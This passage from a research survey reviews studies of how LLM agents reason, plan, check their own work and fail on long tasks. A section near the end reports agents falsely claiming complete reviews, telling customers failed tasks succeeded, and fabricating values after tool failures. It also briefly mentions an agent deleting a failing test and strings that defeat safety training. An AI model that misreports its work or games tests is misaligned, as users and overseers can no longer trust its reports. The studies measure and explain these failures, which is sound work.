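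These results support the claim that thoughts help. The way He and colleagues trained the model bears on whether thoughts are truthful. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, they rewarded each step by comparing the model's code with a reference solution:

reward = 2M / (length of the model's code + length of the reference),

where M is the number of characters in matching passages. If the model writes 100 characters, the reference has 80, and 72 of them match, the reward is 144/180, or 0.8. The thought has to be in the right format, but what it says doesn't affect the reward. He and colleagues chose this deliberately, since different lines of thought can lead to the same correct action. It also means that this stage never penalised the model for a thought that misdescribed the reason for its code.

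### A scratchpad for puzzles and thinking before moving

Some newer agents have a scratchpad tool that does the same job as a ReAct thought. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) measures what one of these scratchpads contributes. In an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

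Moghe and Chin's system used DeepSeek V3.2 with its built-in reasoning switched off. Five agents looked for patterns, and five others turned the findings into programs, which the system tested on the example pairs. It then submitted up to two answers per puzzle. The system solved 57.50% of 400 puzzles when all the agents had a scratchpad, and 51.75% when the agents that wrote the programs did not. A paired comparison estimated the loss at between 2.5 and 9.0 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

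Removing the scratchpad also cut the cost per puzzle from 25 to 17 cents, because the agents wrote less. Moghe and Chin acknowledge that they can't tell whether the scratchpad helped by providing more computation, by giving the agents a private place to work, or both. The agents could still explain themselves in a "reasoning" field when they submitted a program, so the test measures only the value of the additional reasoning in the scratchpad.

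Thinking first may be a disadvantage for some kinds of action. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that see images of a simulated room and control their movement in metres and degrees. It compared how Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus performed when they thought before each action and when they acted directly.

Thinking improved the models' descriptions of what was in view. It also improved planning, which the researchers tested by asking the agent to fetch and place objects using ready-made navigation commands. But thinking lowered success at two tasks that required precise movement: turning until a visible object was centred in view, and getting within a metre of an object across the room.

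Peng and colleagues suggest that too much reasoning interferes with simple actions. That may be true of these two models, but it can't be a general rule, because OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had the best score on both movement tasks of the 15 models they tested. It centred the object in 64% of attempts, and no other model exceeded 45%.

### Changing what the thoughts are about

Removing thoughts can show that they help, but testing whether their content matters requires replacing them with different ones. *ReflAct* (2025) does this by requiring the agent to write at every step about how its current situation relates to its goal, whereas a ReAct agent mostly writes about what to do next.

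In the knife task, for example, a thought about the state alone might be "I am at the countertop, holding a knife", and a thought about the goal alone might be "I need to put a clean knife on the countertop". Relating the two brings out the problem that the knife in the agent's hand isn't clean yet.

In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, agents that only stated their situation or their goal did worse than ReAct agents, while agents that related the two did considerably better. In the earlier ReAct-IM experiment, agents whose thoughts only restated goals and subgoals also did worse on average.

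In *SGG-ReflAct*, Jung and Jung (2026) again changed what the agent's thoughts are about. Early in a long task, the final goal is far off, so comparing it with the current situation gives little guidance. Their agent therefore first lists four subgoals. At each step, it names the current subgoal and reflects on its progress towards it.

With Llama-3.1-8B, this agent solved 50.7% of the 134 ALFWorld games, compared with 35.8% for ReflAct. The 15-point difference exceeds its 12-point margin of error. The share of invalid actions also fell, from 43.3% to 29.9%.

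The new agent has a plan in its context as well as different thoughts, so the plan alone might have improved its results. Jung and Jung point out that the ReflAct paper had already tested adding plans to the agent's context without changing the subject of its thoughts, and found almost no gain. In the new experiments, agents that planned at the start but didn't reflect on their subgoals did much worse than the new agent.

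A plan that named the necessary operations helped the agent, but one that only restated the goal could make it perform worse. Jung and Jung also tried a planner that compared many possible lists of subgoals, using up to 42 calls to the model. In ALFWorld, it scored 2 to 6 points lower than the planner that wrote a single list in one call.

This is the best evidence so far that the content of thoughts matters, because all these agents write something at every step and differ mainly in what they write about. The test is imperfect because the thoughts could also differ in length, and because the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-8B) are old and not trained for reasoning.

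### Replaying a run without its plan

A plan could also lose its influence as the agent goes on. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for this inside the model, using a method they call replay pairing.

Mehta and Datta let an agent play an ALFWorld game normally until just before its second action, then ask it for a step-by-step plan. The plan stays in the history for the rest of the game. They then replay the same game with the request and the plan removed but the rest of the history unchanged, including the thoughts and actions the agent wrote after planning.

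Before each action, they compare the model's hidden states in the two versions. A hidden state is a list of numbers that a layer of the model computes from the text so far (8,192 numbers in Llama-3.1-70B). If h_A is the hidden state with the plan and h_B the one without it, the contrast is

1 − cos(h_A, h_B),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space. The contrast is 0 if both point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. With only two numbers per state, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a contrast of 0.04, while (3, 4) and (5, 0) have a contrast of 0.4.

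Having the plan in the history made much less difference to the model's internal state after a single step. Over 80 tasks with Llama-3.1-70B, the average contrast, which measures this difference, fell from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the next action. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

This doesn't show that the model had forgotten the plan, because the first thought and action after planning are based on the plan and appear in both versions of the history. If the agent plans to wash a knife and then writes that it is looking for a knife to wash, the version without the plan also contains that goal from then on.

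Mehta and Datta acknowledge this problem, along with several others. The two histories differ in length, the position of every later word and the structure of the conversation, and any of these could change the hidden states. To isolate the effect of the plan's content, they would have to replace the plan with filler of the same length or with a shuffled plan, which they haven't done.

In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model tested on 15 tasks, the contrast instead grew during the game, reaching about 0.13. Mehta and Datta treat this as exploratory because the games were longer and the sample was small. A contrast of 0.13 is also close to the level Llama's had fallen to, so the growth doesn't mean that Qwen3 relied on its plan more than Llama did.

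Reasoning models are harder to test this way because they keep restating the plan in later thoughts. For another reasoning model, Mehta and Datta deleted those thoughts from the version without the plan. That created a contrast of about 0.02 even before the agent had written a plan, so the deletion itself was changing the hidden states. Deleting the thoughts from both versions avoids this problem, but Mehta and Datta have only five such pairs.

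A hidden state can also change without changing the action. In the replay without the plan, Mehta and Datta asked the model for its next action each time but discarded the answers. Comparing them with the original actions would have tested directly whether the plan changed what the agent did.

They do offer some indirect evidence about behaviour. In 31 games, another language model judged that the agent had departed from its plan. The contrast fell below 0.05 before the departure in 74% of these games, on average about four and a half steps earlier. But the contrast fell early in most Llama games, so it would often have fallen before a departure even if the two were unrelated. The timing is therefore only weak evidence that the agents strayed because the plan had lost its influence. In a separate experiment on 30 tasks, repeatedly putting the plan back into the context made no clear difference,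 and the number of tasks solved differed by at most one between versions.

### Keeping the plan but losing the history

Agents on long tasks eventually run out of room for their history, and the surrounding program has to delete or summarise some of it. If the plan were the most important part, keeping it should preserve most of the agent's performance. Mehta and Datta tested this with Llama-3.1-70B on 30 ALFWorld tasks, running each task five times under four policies:

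| What the agent could read | Runs solved (of 150) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85 | 56.7 |
| Instructions and the last four messages | 33 | 22.0 |
| The same, plus the plan | 31 | 20.7 |
| The same, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 37 | 24.7 |

Cutting the history removed well over half of the agent's successes, and keeping the plan didn't restore them. This makes sense in ALFWorld because a plan to find a knife, wash it and put it on the countertop doesn't record which drawers the agent has already searched.

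Mehta and Datta present these figures as descriptive only. They no longer have the results for individual tasks, so they can't calculate a proper margin of error, and the prompt differed from the one in their other experiments. The test also omits the most relevant condition here, the full history without the plan, so it shows that a plan can't replace a record of what has happened, but not whether a plan helps an agent that has that record.

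### Whether the text means what it says

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the text a model writes before its answer can't be read as an account of how the model reached that answer. They call this text "intermediate tokens" (tokens are the units in which a model writes) and argue that words like "thinking" give people false confidence in the results. They ask whether the text leads to the answer "in some logical way" or only changes the probabilities of the words that follow.

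A model like DeepSeek-R1 writes pages of informal reasoning, and its steps are hard to check. Researchers therefore trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The training data contained each maze, a record of how the A* search algorithm solved it, and the resulting path. The trained models wrote their own search records before giving a path, and a program could check every step. Valid records were only loosely correlated with correct paths, especially in mazes unlike those in the training data.

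In one experiment, the group swapped the records. Each training example contained one maze, the search record of a different maze, and then the correct path through the original one. Models trained on this data found paths at least as well as models trained on matching records. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed matching and swapped records. The researchers suggest that a consistent pattern in the training data matters more than what the records mean.

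When the group used reinforcement learning to reward models for correct paths, accuracy rose, but the records didn't necessarily become more valid. In models trained on swapped records, hardly any records were valid even after accuracy had improved.

The group also trained Llama and Qwen models, which, unlike the maze models, had already learned ordinary language. The task was to answer questions that break down into smaller, checkable ones. Some models learned from correct intermediate steps and others from incorrect steps, always followed by the right final answer. The models trained on incorrect steps did better than those trained on correct steps, which still often gave the right answer after writing wrong steps.

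These experiments are good evidence that intermediate text can help even when it is incorrect, and that a correct answer doesn't show that the steps before it were correct. They don't show that models in general ignore the content of their text. In the swapped data, the record never contained useful information about the maze, so the model would be expected to learn not to rely on it. An agent whose training included sensible thoughts may well have learned to use them.

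The experiments are also consistent with the results from ReflAct, where changing the subject of the thoughts changed how well an agent played. That is evidence that the content of the thoughts matters. Kambhampati and colleagues mainly dispute that the text is a truthful account users can rely on.

They offer an alternative explanation, which they call speculative. For a task T, there may be some extra text PA (for "prompt augmentation") that makes the model more likely to solve it:

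P(solved, given T and PA) > P(solved, given T alone).

On this view, a reasoning model has learned to write such text for itself. Text doesn't have to make sense to people to have a strong effect on a model. For example, researchers have found meaningless strings that get models to ignore their safety training.

MiniMax's results fit this explanation as well as the ordinary one. Deleting old thoughts would hurt an agent whether the thoughts contained readable conclusions or only text that happened to make the right actions more likely. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by rewording the thoughts without changing their meaning. If the agent relies on that meaning, it should do about as well as before.

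DeepSeek drew attention to an "aha moment" in which its model seemed to realise something, and other researchers have found what look like several voices debating a problem in a model's text. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that models learn from human writing and will imitate such phrases, and that these studies don't connect what the text describes with the final answer.

Safety researchers who want to monitor models by reading their reasoning also take an opposing view, and have asked developers to keep that reasoning readable. Kambhampati and colleagues take this request as an admission that the link between text and answer is fragile, and would rather verify the answer itself. But a fragile signal can still be useful. If a coding agent writes that it will delete a failing test and then does so, a monitor reading the thought gets a warning, even if the thought doesn't fully explain the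 action.

Some direct evidence supports the critics' concern about trust. In one of the group's studies, people who couldn't check an answer were more likely to accept a wrong one when they also saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it. In another, the long, meandering text from DeepSeek-R1 was the most useful for training other models, but people found it the hardest to follow.

They don't extend their argument to tool calls, which must have a definite meaning for the program that receives them and may have irreversible effects, so in a ReAct agent it applies to the thoughts but not the actions. Agents are easier to test than models that only answer questions because each thought comes before a command with a definite meaning. If the agent writes that it will wash the knife and then goes to the sink, the thought and the command agree. A tester can check whether the thought affected the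 command by changing "wash" to "heat" and seeing whether the agent goes to the microwave instead.

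## Whether agents can check their own plans

A thought can also help an agent catch a mistake, such as an impossible next action in its plan. An agent that can't recognise a bad plan can't repair it, so it will carry the plan out or present it as a solution.

An agent can check its plan by rereading it and comparing each step with the rules, or by acting, such as running a program or opening a drawer, and observing the result. A model that gives a single answer without tools can only reread, but an agent in a loop can do both.

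Many researchers expected checking to be much easier than planning. An agent can check the six-action plan for the three-block problem by doing what VAL does, with at most three preconditions to look up for each action. Finding the plan requires choosing among several actions at every step, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. If a model could check plans better than it could make them, it could criticise its own plans and improve them round by round.

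Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubted that language models are better at checking answers than at producing them. Checking can be easier than solving for a program that computes its answer, but if a language model mostly recalls something similar to what it has seen before, it has no particular reason to be better at checking.

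### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on four kinds of problem, with 100 problems of each kind. In the Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. The other two kinds were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld.

After each answer, the researchers asked GPT-4 in a separate prompt whether the answer was right. If GPT-4 found fault with it, they added the criticism and all earlier attempts to the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other conditions, a sound verifier, such as VAL for plans, checked the answers instead. For the last column, the researchers repeated the original question up to 15 times, without feedback, until the verifier accepted an answer. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

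| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Verifier, right or wrong only | Verifier names first error | Verifier, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-checking lowered the score on three of the four tasks. GPT-4's wrong verdicts explain why:

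| Task | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Graph colouring | 6.5 | 95.8 |
| Blocksworld | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5 | 97.1 |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers. When it criticised an answer, it often cited connections that the graph did not have. A model that rejects nearly everything will discard a correct first attempt and may end up with a worse one when the rounds run out.

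Blocksworld was an exception. If 40% of GPT-4's plans are right and its verdicts are as reliable as in the table, it accepts 0.4 × 0.845 + 0.6 × 0.186 = 0.45 of all plans, and about 75% of those it accepts are right. That is a poor verifier but a useful one. (The paper puts the accuracy of these verdicts at 71.8%, but its own error counts give 82.4%.)

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little, because repeating the question helped about as much. This holds for three of the tasks, but in Blocksworld GPT-4 solved 87% of problems when told the first error VAL found, compared with 60% when told only that the plan was wrong. That 27-point gap is more than twice the margin of error of about 12 points. GPT-4 could evidently use correct criticism well, even though it was bad at producing it.

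### LLM-Modulo

The same group proposed leaving the checks to other programs. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. The language model reads the problem and proposes a complete plan.
2. If a critic needs the plan in a special format, the model or another program translates it.
3. A set of critics tests the plan. Hard critics check whether it is correct. They include VAL and programs that test limits such as a travel budget. Soft critics judge style and preferences, and these can be language models.
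4. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt. It may tell the model only to try again, or it may list one error, all the errors or a suggested change.
5. The model proposes another plan, and the loop continues until at least all the hard critics accept or the rounds run out.

With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of Logistics problems. GPT-4 alone solved about 35% of the Blocksworld problems. On a travel-planning benchmark, the best prompting method had a success rate of 0.7% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Critics for budgets and common sense raised the success rate sixfold within ten rounds, but only to about 4%.

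Any plan the loop returns is guaranteed to have passed every hard critic. The loop may not return a plan, however, because that depends on the model proposing a good one. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rarely did, and the loop solved only about 10% of the problems. The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes in the critics' description of the world or requirements that no critic tests. If no critic checks opening hours, for example, an approved travel plan can include a museum visit at midnight.

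### Strong plans without an external verifier

Two later studies found that models could do much more without outside help. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had the model imitate VAL. They defined every action in the prompt and had the model go through the plan in order, check each action's preconditions and write down the resulting state. If the model found an error, they added the plan and the criticism to the next prompt. They used VAL only to score the final answers.

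On PlanBench's Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate from 49.8% to 89.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. When Gemini took a majority vote over five criticisms of each plan, it did almost as well as with verdicts from the plan validator VAL. On harder Logistics problems, self-critique raised the success rate only from 18.9% to 32.8%. The smaller model Gemma-2 27B didn't improve on Blocksworld.

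A language model can check its own plan by rereading it if it follows a proper checking procedure and the plan is short, as in these Blocksworld problems. GPT-4's failures therefore do not reflect a limit on language models in general.

In *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) have the model check its plan as it writes it. Their method, AoT+, extends the earlier Algorithm of Thoughts (AoT). The examples in its prompt show a search, including its dead ends. In one, the solver starts to put block D on block C, notices that C isn't clear, and goes back to clear it first. The examples also restate the position of every block after every few actions, so the model can read the current state instead of reconstructing it from the whole history. The model writes everything in a single response, without an external checker.

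| Model | Blocksworld, chain-of-thought | Blocksworld, LLM-Modulo | Blocksworld, AoT+ | Logistics, chain-of-thought | Logistics, LLM-Modulo | Logistics, AoT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 82 | 82 | 14 | 70 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 48 | 73 | 16 | 56 | 70 |
| Claude | 43 | 19 | 82 | 27 | 26 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25 | 34 | 77 | 5 | 30 | 75 |

Most of the gain came from restating the positions. With the older AoT prompt, which shows dead ends but doesn't restate positions, GPT-4 reached only 45% on Blocksworld. AoT+ also used fewer tokens than LLM-Modulo, about 2,070 per Blocksworld problem instead of 6,450.

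The comparison with LLM-Modulo is less convincing for models other than GPT-4. A sound verifier accepts every correct plan, so the loop should never do worse than the model's first attempt. Yet Claude scored 19% with LLM-Modulo and 43% with plain chain-of-thought prompting. Either the loop's first prompt was worse than the chain-of-thought prompt, or the program failed to parse Claude's answers. Sel and colleagues used the LLM-Modulo group's own code and suggest that the problem is partly due to the code being tuned for GPT-4.

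They also tested ordinary self-critique, which raised GPT-4's Blocksworld score only from 35% to 39% in up to ten rounds. But in the prompt printed in their appendix, the first example of a check rejects a valid plan because of an action that isn't in the plan. This serious error makes the low score weak evidence of how well GPT-4 could criticise its plans.

AoT+ shows that GPT-4 could plan much better than its earlier scores suggested, but it doesn't guarantee correct plans. Using AoT+, GPT-4 still got 18% of the Blocksworld problems wrong. A developer could use AoT+ to write the plans and VAL to check them.

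### Catching errors while the model is still writing

LLM-Modulo tests only complete plans, so a model can keep reasoning for pages after an early mistake. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, including Kambhampati, 2026) checks the reasoning while the model writes it. At paragraph breaks, tool calls or phrases such as "But wait", the system starts a second copy of the model from the same text and prompts it for the facts a verifier program needs, such as the moves so far in a maze. The verifier checks these facts while the original copy keeps writing.

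If the program finds no violation, the original copy continues uninterrupted. Otherwise, the system discards everything written since the check began, inserts an error message and lets the model continue from there. Tool calls that change data must wait until the check finishes. After five failed corrections, the system returns no solution.

For customer service and similar tasks, a leading language model writes the verifiers from the company's rulebook. In one version, it also proves in Lean that each verifier matches a formal statement of its rule, so a person only has to review the formal statements. With these checks, Qwen3-30B's success rate on the telecom tasks in τ²-bench rose from 32% to 87%.

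Every answer is guaranteed to satisfy the verifiers unless the system extracts the wrong facts from the text. When that happens, a verifier can approve a maze route that differs from the one the model is following. Tool calls carry less of this risk because an ordinary program can read them directly.

Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, use a verifier only to prepare the prompt, after which the model plans alone. On a set of practice problems, a simulator finds the first impossible action in each of the model's plans. They ignore later errors, which may only be consequences of the first. They then add the correct answer for that step to the prompt, for example that an agent in cell (3,4) can move only north or south.

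Kumar and Cohen tested DeepSeek V3 on finding a route between two rooms on an 8-by-8 grid. With corrections from 60 practice problems, 89% of its plans broke no rules, compared with 40% using the same prompt without corrections. The figure was 51% when the model criticised and revised its own plan, and 59% with a majority vote over five attempts. The model had a map of the walls in every condition, so it often failed to apply information that was already in its prompt. Corrections about particular cells may partly teach it the layout of one grid, but Kumar and Cohen also found gains in Blocksworld and Sokoban.

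### Running code

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) compared reasoning with and without the ability to run programs. The model must reconstruct a long logical formula one term at a time. At each step, it receives the terms found so far and 32 new examples, and must cancel the effect of the known terms to identify the next one. There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right 0.45% of the time. The step requires more calculation as the number of known terms grows.

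With 255 known terms and no tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 1 of 100 problems and Claude Opus 4.8 solved none. When they could run code, Sol solved 44 of 50 and Opus solved 49 of 50. Four of Sol's six failures were server errors.

Koplow and colleagues then tested whether the models had benefited from running code or only from the chance to reflect and revise. They used two small Qwen3 reasoning models that had just solved a step with code. For the next step, the models could read their successful program and its output and revise their answer up to three times, but they couldn't run anything. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 0.2% to 0%, and the larger model's stayed at 0.4%, so both did no better than guessing.

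This is strong evidence that rereading cannot replace execution when a task requires long, exact calculations. But much of the benefit of running code came from the calculation itself. With 127 known terms, the larger Qwen3 model often needed only one run, so it wasn't using the output to correct an earlier attempt. The smaller model had to run and revise its program several times. The researchers did not repeat the reflection test with Sol or Opus, which might have caught more of their own errors.

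### Looking before acting

Some of what looks like self-correction in a ReAct agent depends on checks made by its environment. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that a simulator such as ALFWorld acts as a verifier, although researchers often don't describe it as one. When an agent tries to clean a knife at a countertop and gets the reply "Nothing happens", the simulator has checked the action's preconditions. The agent gets this check only after trying the action, which does no harm in ALFWorld but could be disastrous elsewhere.

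*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gave agents no chance to recover from such mistakes, because a single impossible action ended the task. The agents had separate tools for inspecting the world and for changing it, and a hidden PDDL model checked every action. In another condition, the same language models read a full description of the task and wrote a complete plan without acting.

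The best success rate on solvable tasks was 40% for agents, compared with 78% for models that wrote a complete plan, even though the agents could have used their first few calls to fetch the description, worked out the whole plan and then carried it out. The agents changed the world far more often than they inspected it, and most failed runs ended with an impossible action. Adding a separate critic or a memory of past reflections did not improve on ReAct.

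Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the systems recognised this in fewer than 10% of attempts. The results show that being able to look helps an agent little if it doesn't do so. The four models included older, cheaper ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so current agents may do better.

### How often coding agents test their work, and how well

Coding agents can check their work by running the code they have written, but how often they do so varies by model. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its finished program in every trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 80% of trials, GPT-5 in 53%, and Gemini Flash in none.

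Agents that run more tests don't always solve more tasks. On one software task in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), Claude Opus 5 ran tests 9.2 times on average and GPT-5.6 Sol 3.6 times, but they solved it equally often. Developers can also prompt an agent to check its work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) distinguishes four ways to do this: instructions at the start, reminders during the work, a gate when the agent tries to finish, and a separate model as critic.

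In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurements of how well these checks work. They tested ten command-line agents. In each run, they identified the first complete solution, recreated it in a fresh environment and scored it with the benchmark's official tests, so they could compare the agent's own verdict with the test result.

| Measure | Average (%) |
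|---|---|
| Agent checks its first complete solution | 99.5 |
| Check finds an error when the solution is wrong | 61.4 |
| Solution is wrong when the check finds an error | 92.7 |
| Check finds no error when the solution is right | 90.3 |
| Solution is right when the check finds no error | 51.5 |
| Agent repairs an error it has found | 49.4 |

These agents almost always checked their solutions, and the errors they found were usually real. But a solution that passed was right only about half the time. The averages imply that roughly three in ten first solutions were right, so a solution that passed was more likely to be right, but far from certain to be. Passes are probably unreliable partly because the agent designs its own tests, so if it has misunderstood the task, its tests may be wrong in the same way.

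Checking and repair still helped. Success rates rose by an average of 25.4 points from the first complete solution to the last. In one example, an agent wrote a script that waits for a database to start, then tested it with an address that included a port number. The error message showed that the script had treated the server's address as the name of the database. The agent could easily have missed this if it had only reread its code.

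Agents can also learn to check their work better. Luo and colleagues had a small model produce a solution, then had a stronger model take over to test and repair it. After training on these continuations, the small models' success rate rose by 10 to 17 percentage points. Kambhampati and colleagues had argued in 2024 that there was no reason to expect good criticism from a model unless it had trained on corrections as well as correct answers, and the continuations supplied such corrections.

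### False reports of success

An agent that finishes a task also has to report truthfully what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on twelve models to review sets of files, such as a collection of proofs or the code of a payment service. All the files fitted into the models' context. A file counted as read if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file.

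By this lenient measure, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, they falsely claimed that their review was complete, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the unread files. The table shows results for some of the models.

| Model | Read every file (% of runs) | False claim of completeness (% of incomplete runs) | Gap not mentioned (% of incomplete runs) |
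|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 73.6 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 73.7 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 57.6 | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 59.0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 9.8 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 55.0 | 30.0 |

An agent could have avoided these false claims by comparing the list of files with the record of what it had opened, which is much easier than checking a plan. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

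*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined customer service runs that had failed according to the company's database. In 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs (about a tenth of all runs in those two areas), the agent still told the customer that it had completed the task. In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was only 3%. This suggests that an outside check helps, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

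Advani found that asking another language model to read the record was a poor safeguard. Given one false success and one real success, the best of five judge models would pick out the false one at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to accept a success claim when the closing message sounded confident. A simple program trained on the words in the records would pick correctly 83% of the time.

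Some false reports are easy to prevent. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases. This depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response identified the failure. When it did, the agents reported the failure honestly. Adding one sentence about failures to the prompt also cut dishonest answers to about a tenth.

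## How agents fail on long tasks

If an agent never repairs a mistake and its mistakes are independent of each other, its chance of finishing a task of n steps is pⁿ, where p is its chance of getting one step right. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 69-step task about half the time. At 99.9% per step, it would finish a 100-step task about 90% of the time and a 690-step task about half the time. Making a tenth as many mistakes therefore lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

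Repairing mistakes has the same effect as making fewer of them. If each step is correct with probability p and the agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes, the chance that a step does lasting damage falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). With p at 99% and r at 90%, the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The command-line agents that Luo and colleagues tested found and repaired about 30% of their wrong solutions. That figure is for whole solutions, but with p still at 99%, an agent that repaired single steps at the same rate would finish 100 steps about half the time.

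Real mistakes are rarely independent, since an agent that misreads its task will get many steps wrong. Some mistakes also cannot be undone, like buying the wrong product in WebShop. The formula also does not distinguish choosing the wrong step from choosing the right step but carrying it out incorrectly. Researchers argued over this distinction in the summer of 2025.

### Carrying out steps and finding them

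In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase one piece at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from the first of three pegs to the third. The solver moves one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

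A short rule solves the Tower of Hanoi. Every other move takes the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Anyone who knows this rule can carry out the long list of moves without having to work out a solution.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to write the full list of moves without tools. In the Tower of Hanoi, their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

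Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Supplying the Tower of Hanoi algorithm may have added little because the models had probably seen it many times in training, but the result was the same for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue pieces swap sides. This suggests that the models mainly had trouble carrying out the steps.

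In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the models had been cutting long answers short. Some had written that they would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for a 12-disk solution, but the collapse came well before that. Lawsen therefore argued that the models stopped before the limit forced them to.

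In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. A model that had stopped to save space would have left a correct but unfinished list. To test whether random word choices were causing the errors, they also reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable next word. It collapsed at eight disks, one disk sooner than with random choices.

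A fixed error rate per move doesn't explain the results either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the complete solution for 10, so the first 1,023 moves are identical. Either chance played a large part, or the larger puzzle caused the model to make errors on moves it could otherwise get right.

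Lawsen's second objection was right, because Shojaee and colleagues had counted models as failing on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. The puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three can't be solved. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles, but pointed out that the models had mostly failed from three pairs on, where 11 crossings are enough.

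Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials. The models could evidently write out the method, which supports the view that they had failed at carrying it out. The result is little evidence about whether they could find a method for a new puzzle, because writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise.

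In September 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. To rule out answer length as a cause, they had the model write only a few moves at a time and continue from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without getting closer to a solution.

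On solvable River Crossing puzzles, though, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The 100-pair puzzle takes about 200 crossings, but it can be solved by repeatedly sending two pairs across and one pair back. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat, a much shorter puzzle with very few valid solutions.

A task's length alone is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty. The 100-pair crossing takes many moves, but the solver has to keep track of very little. In the Tower of Hanoi, every move depends on where all the disks are, and the solver can lose track of them. The five-pair crossing takes few moves, but its solution is hard to find.

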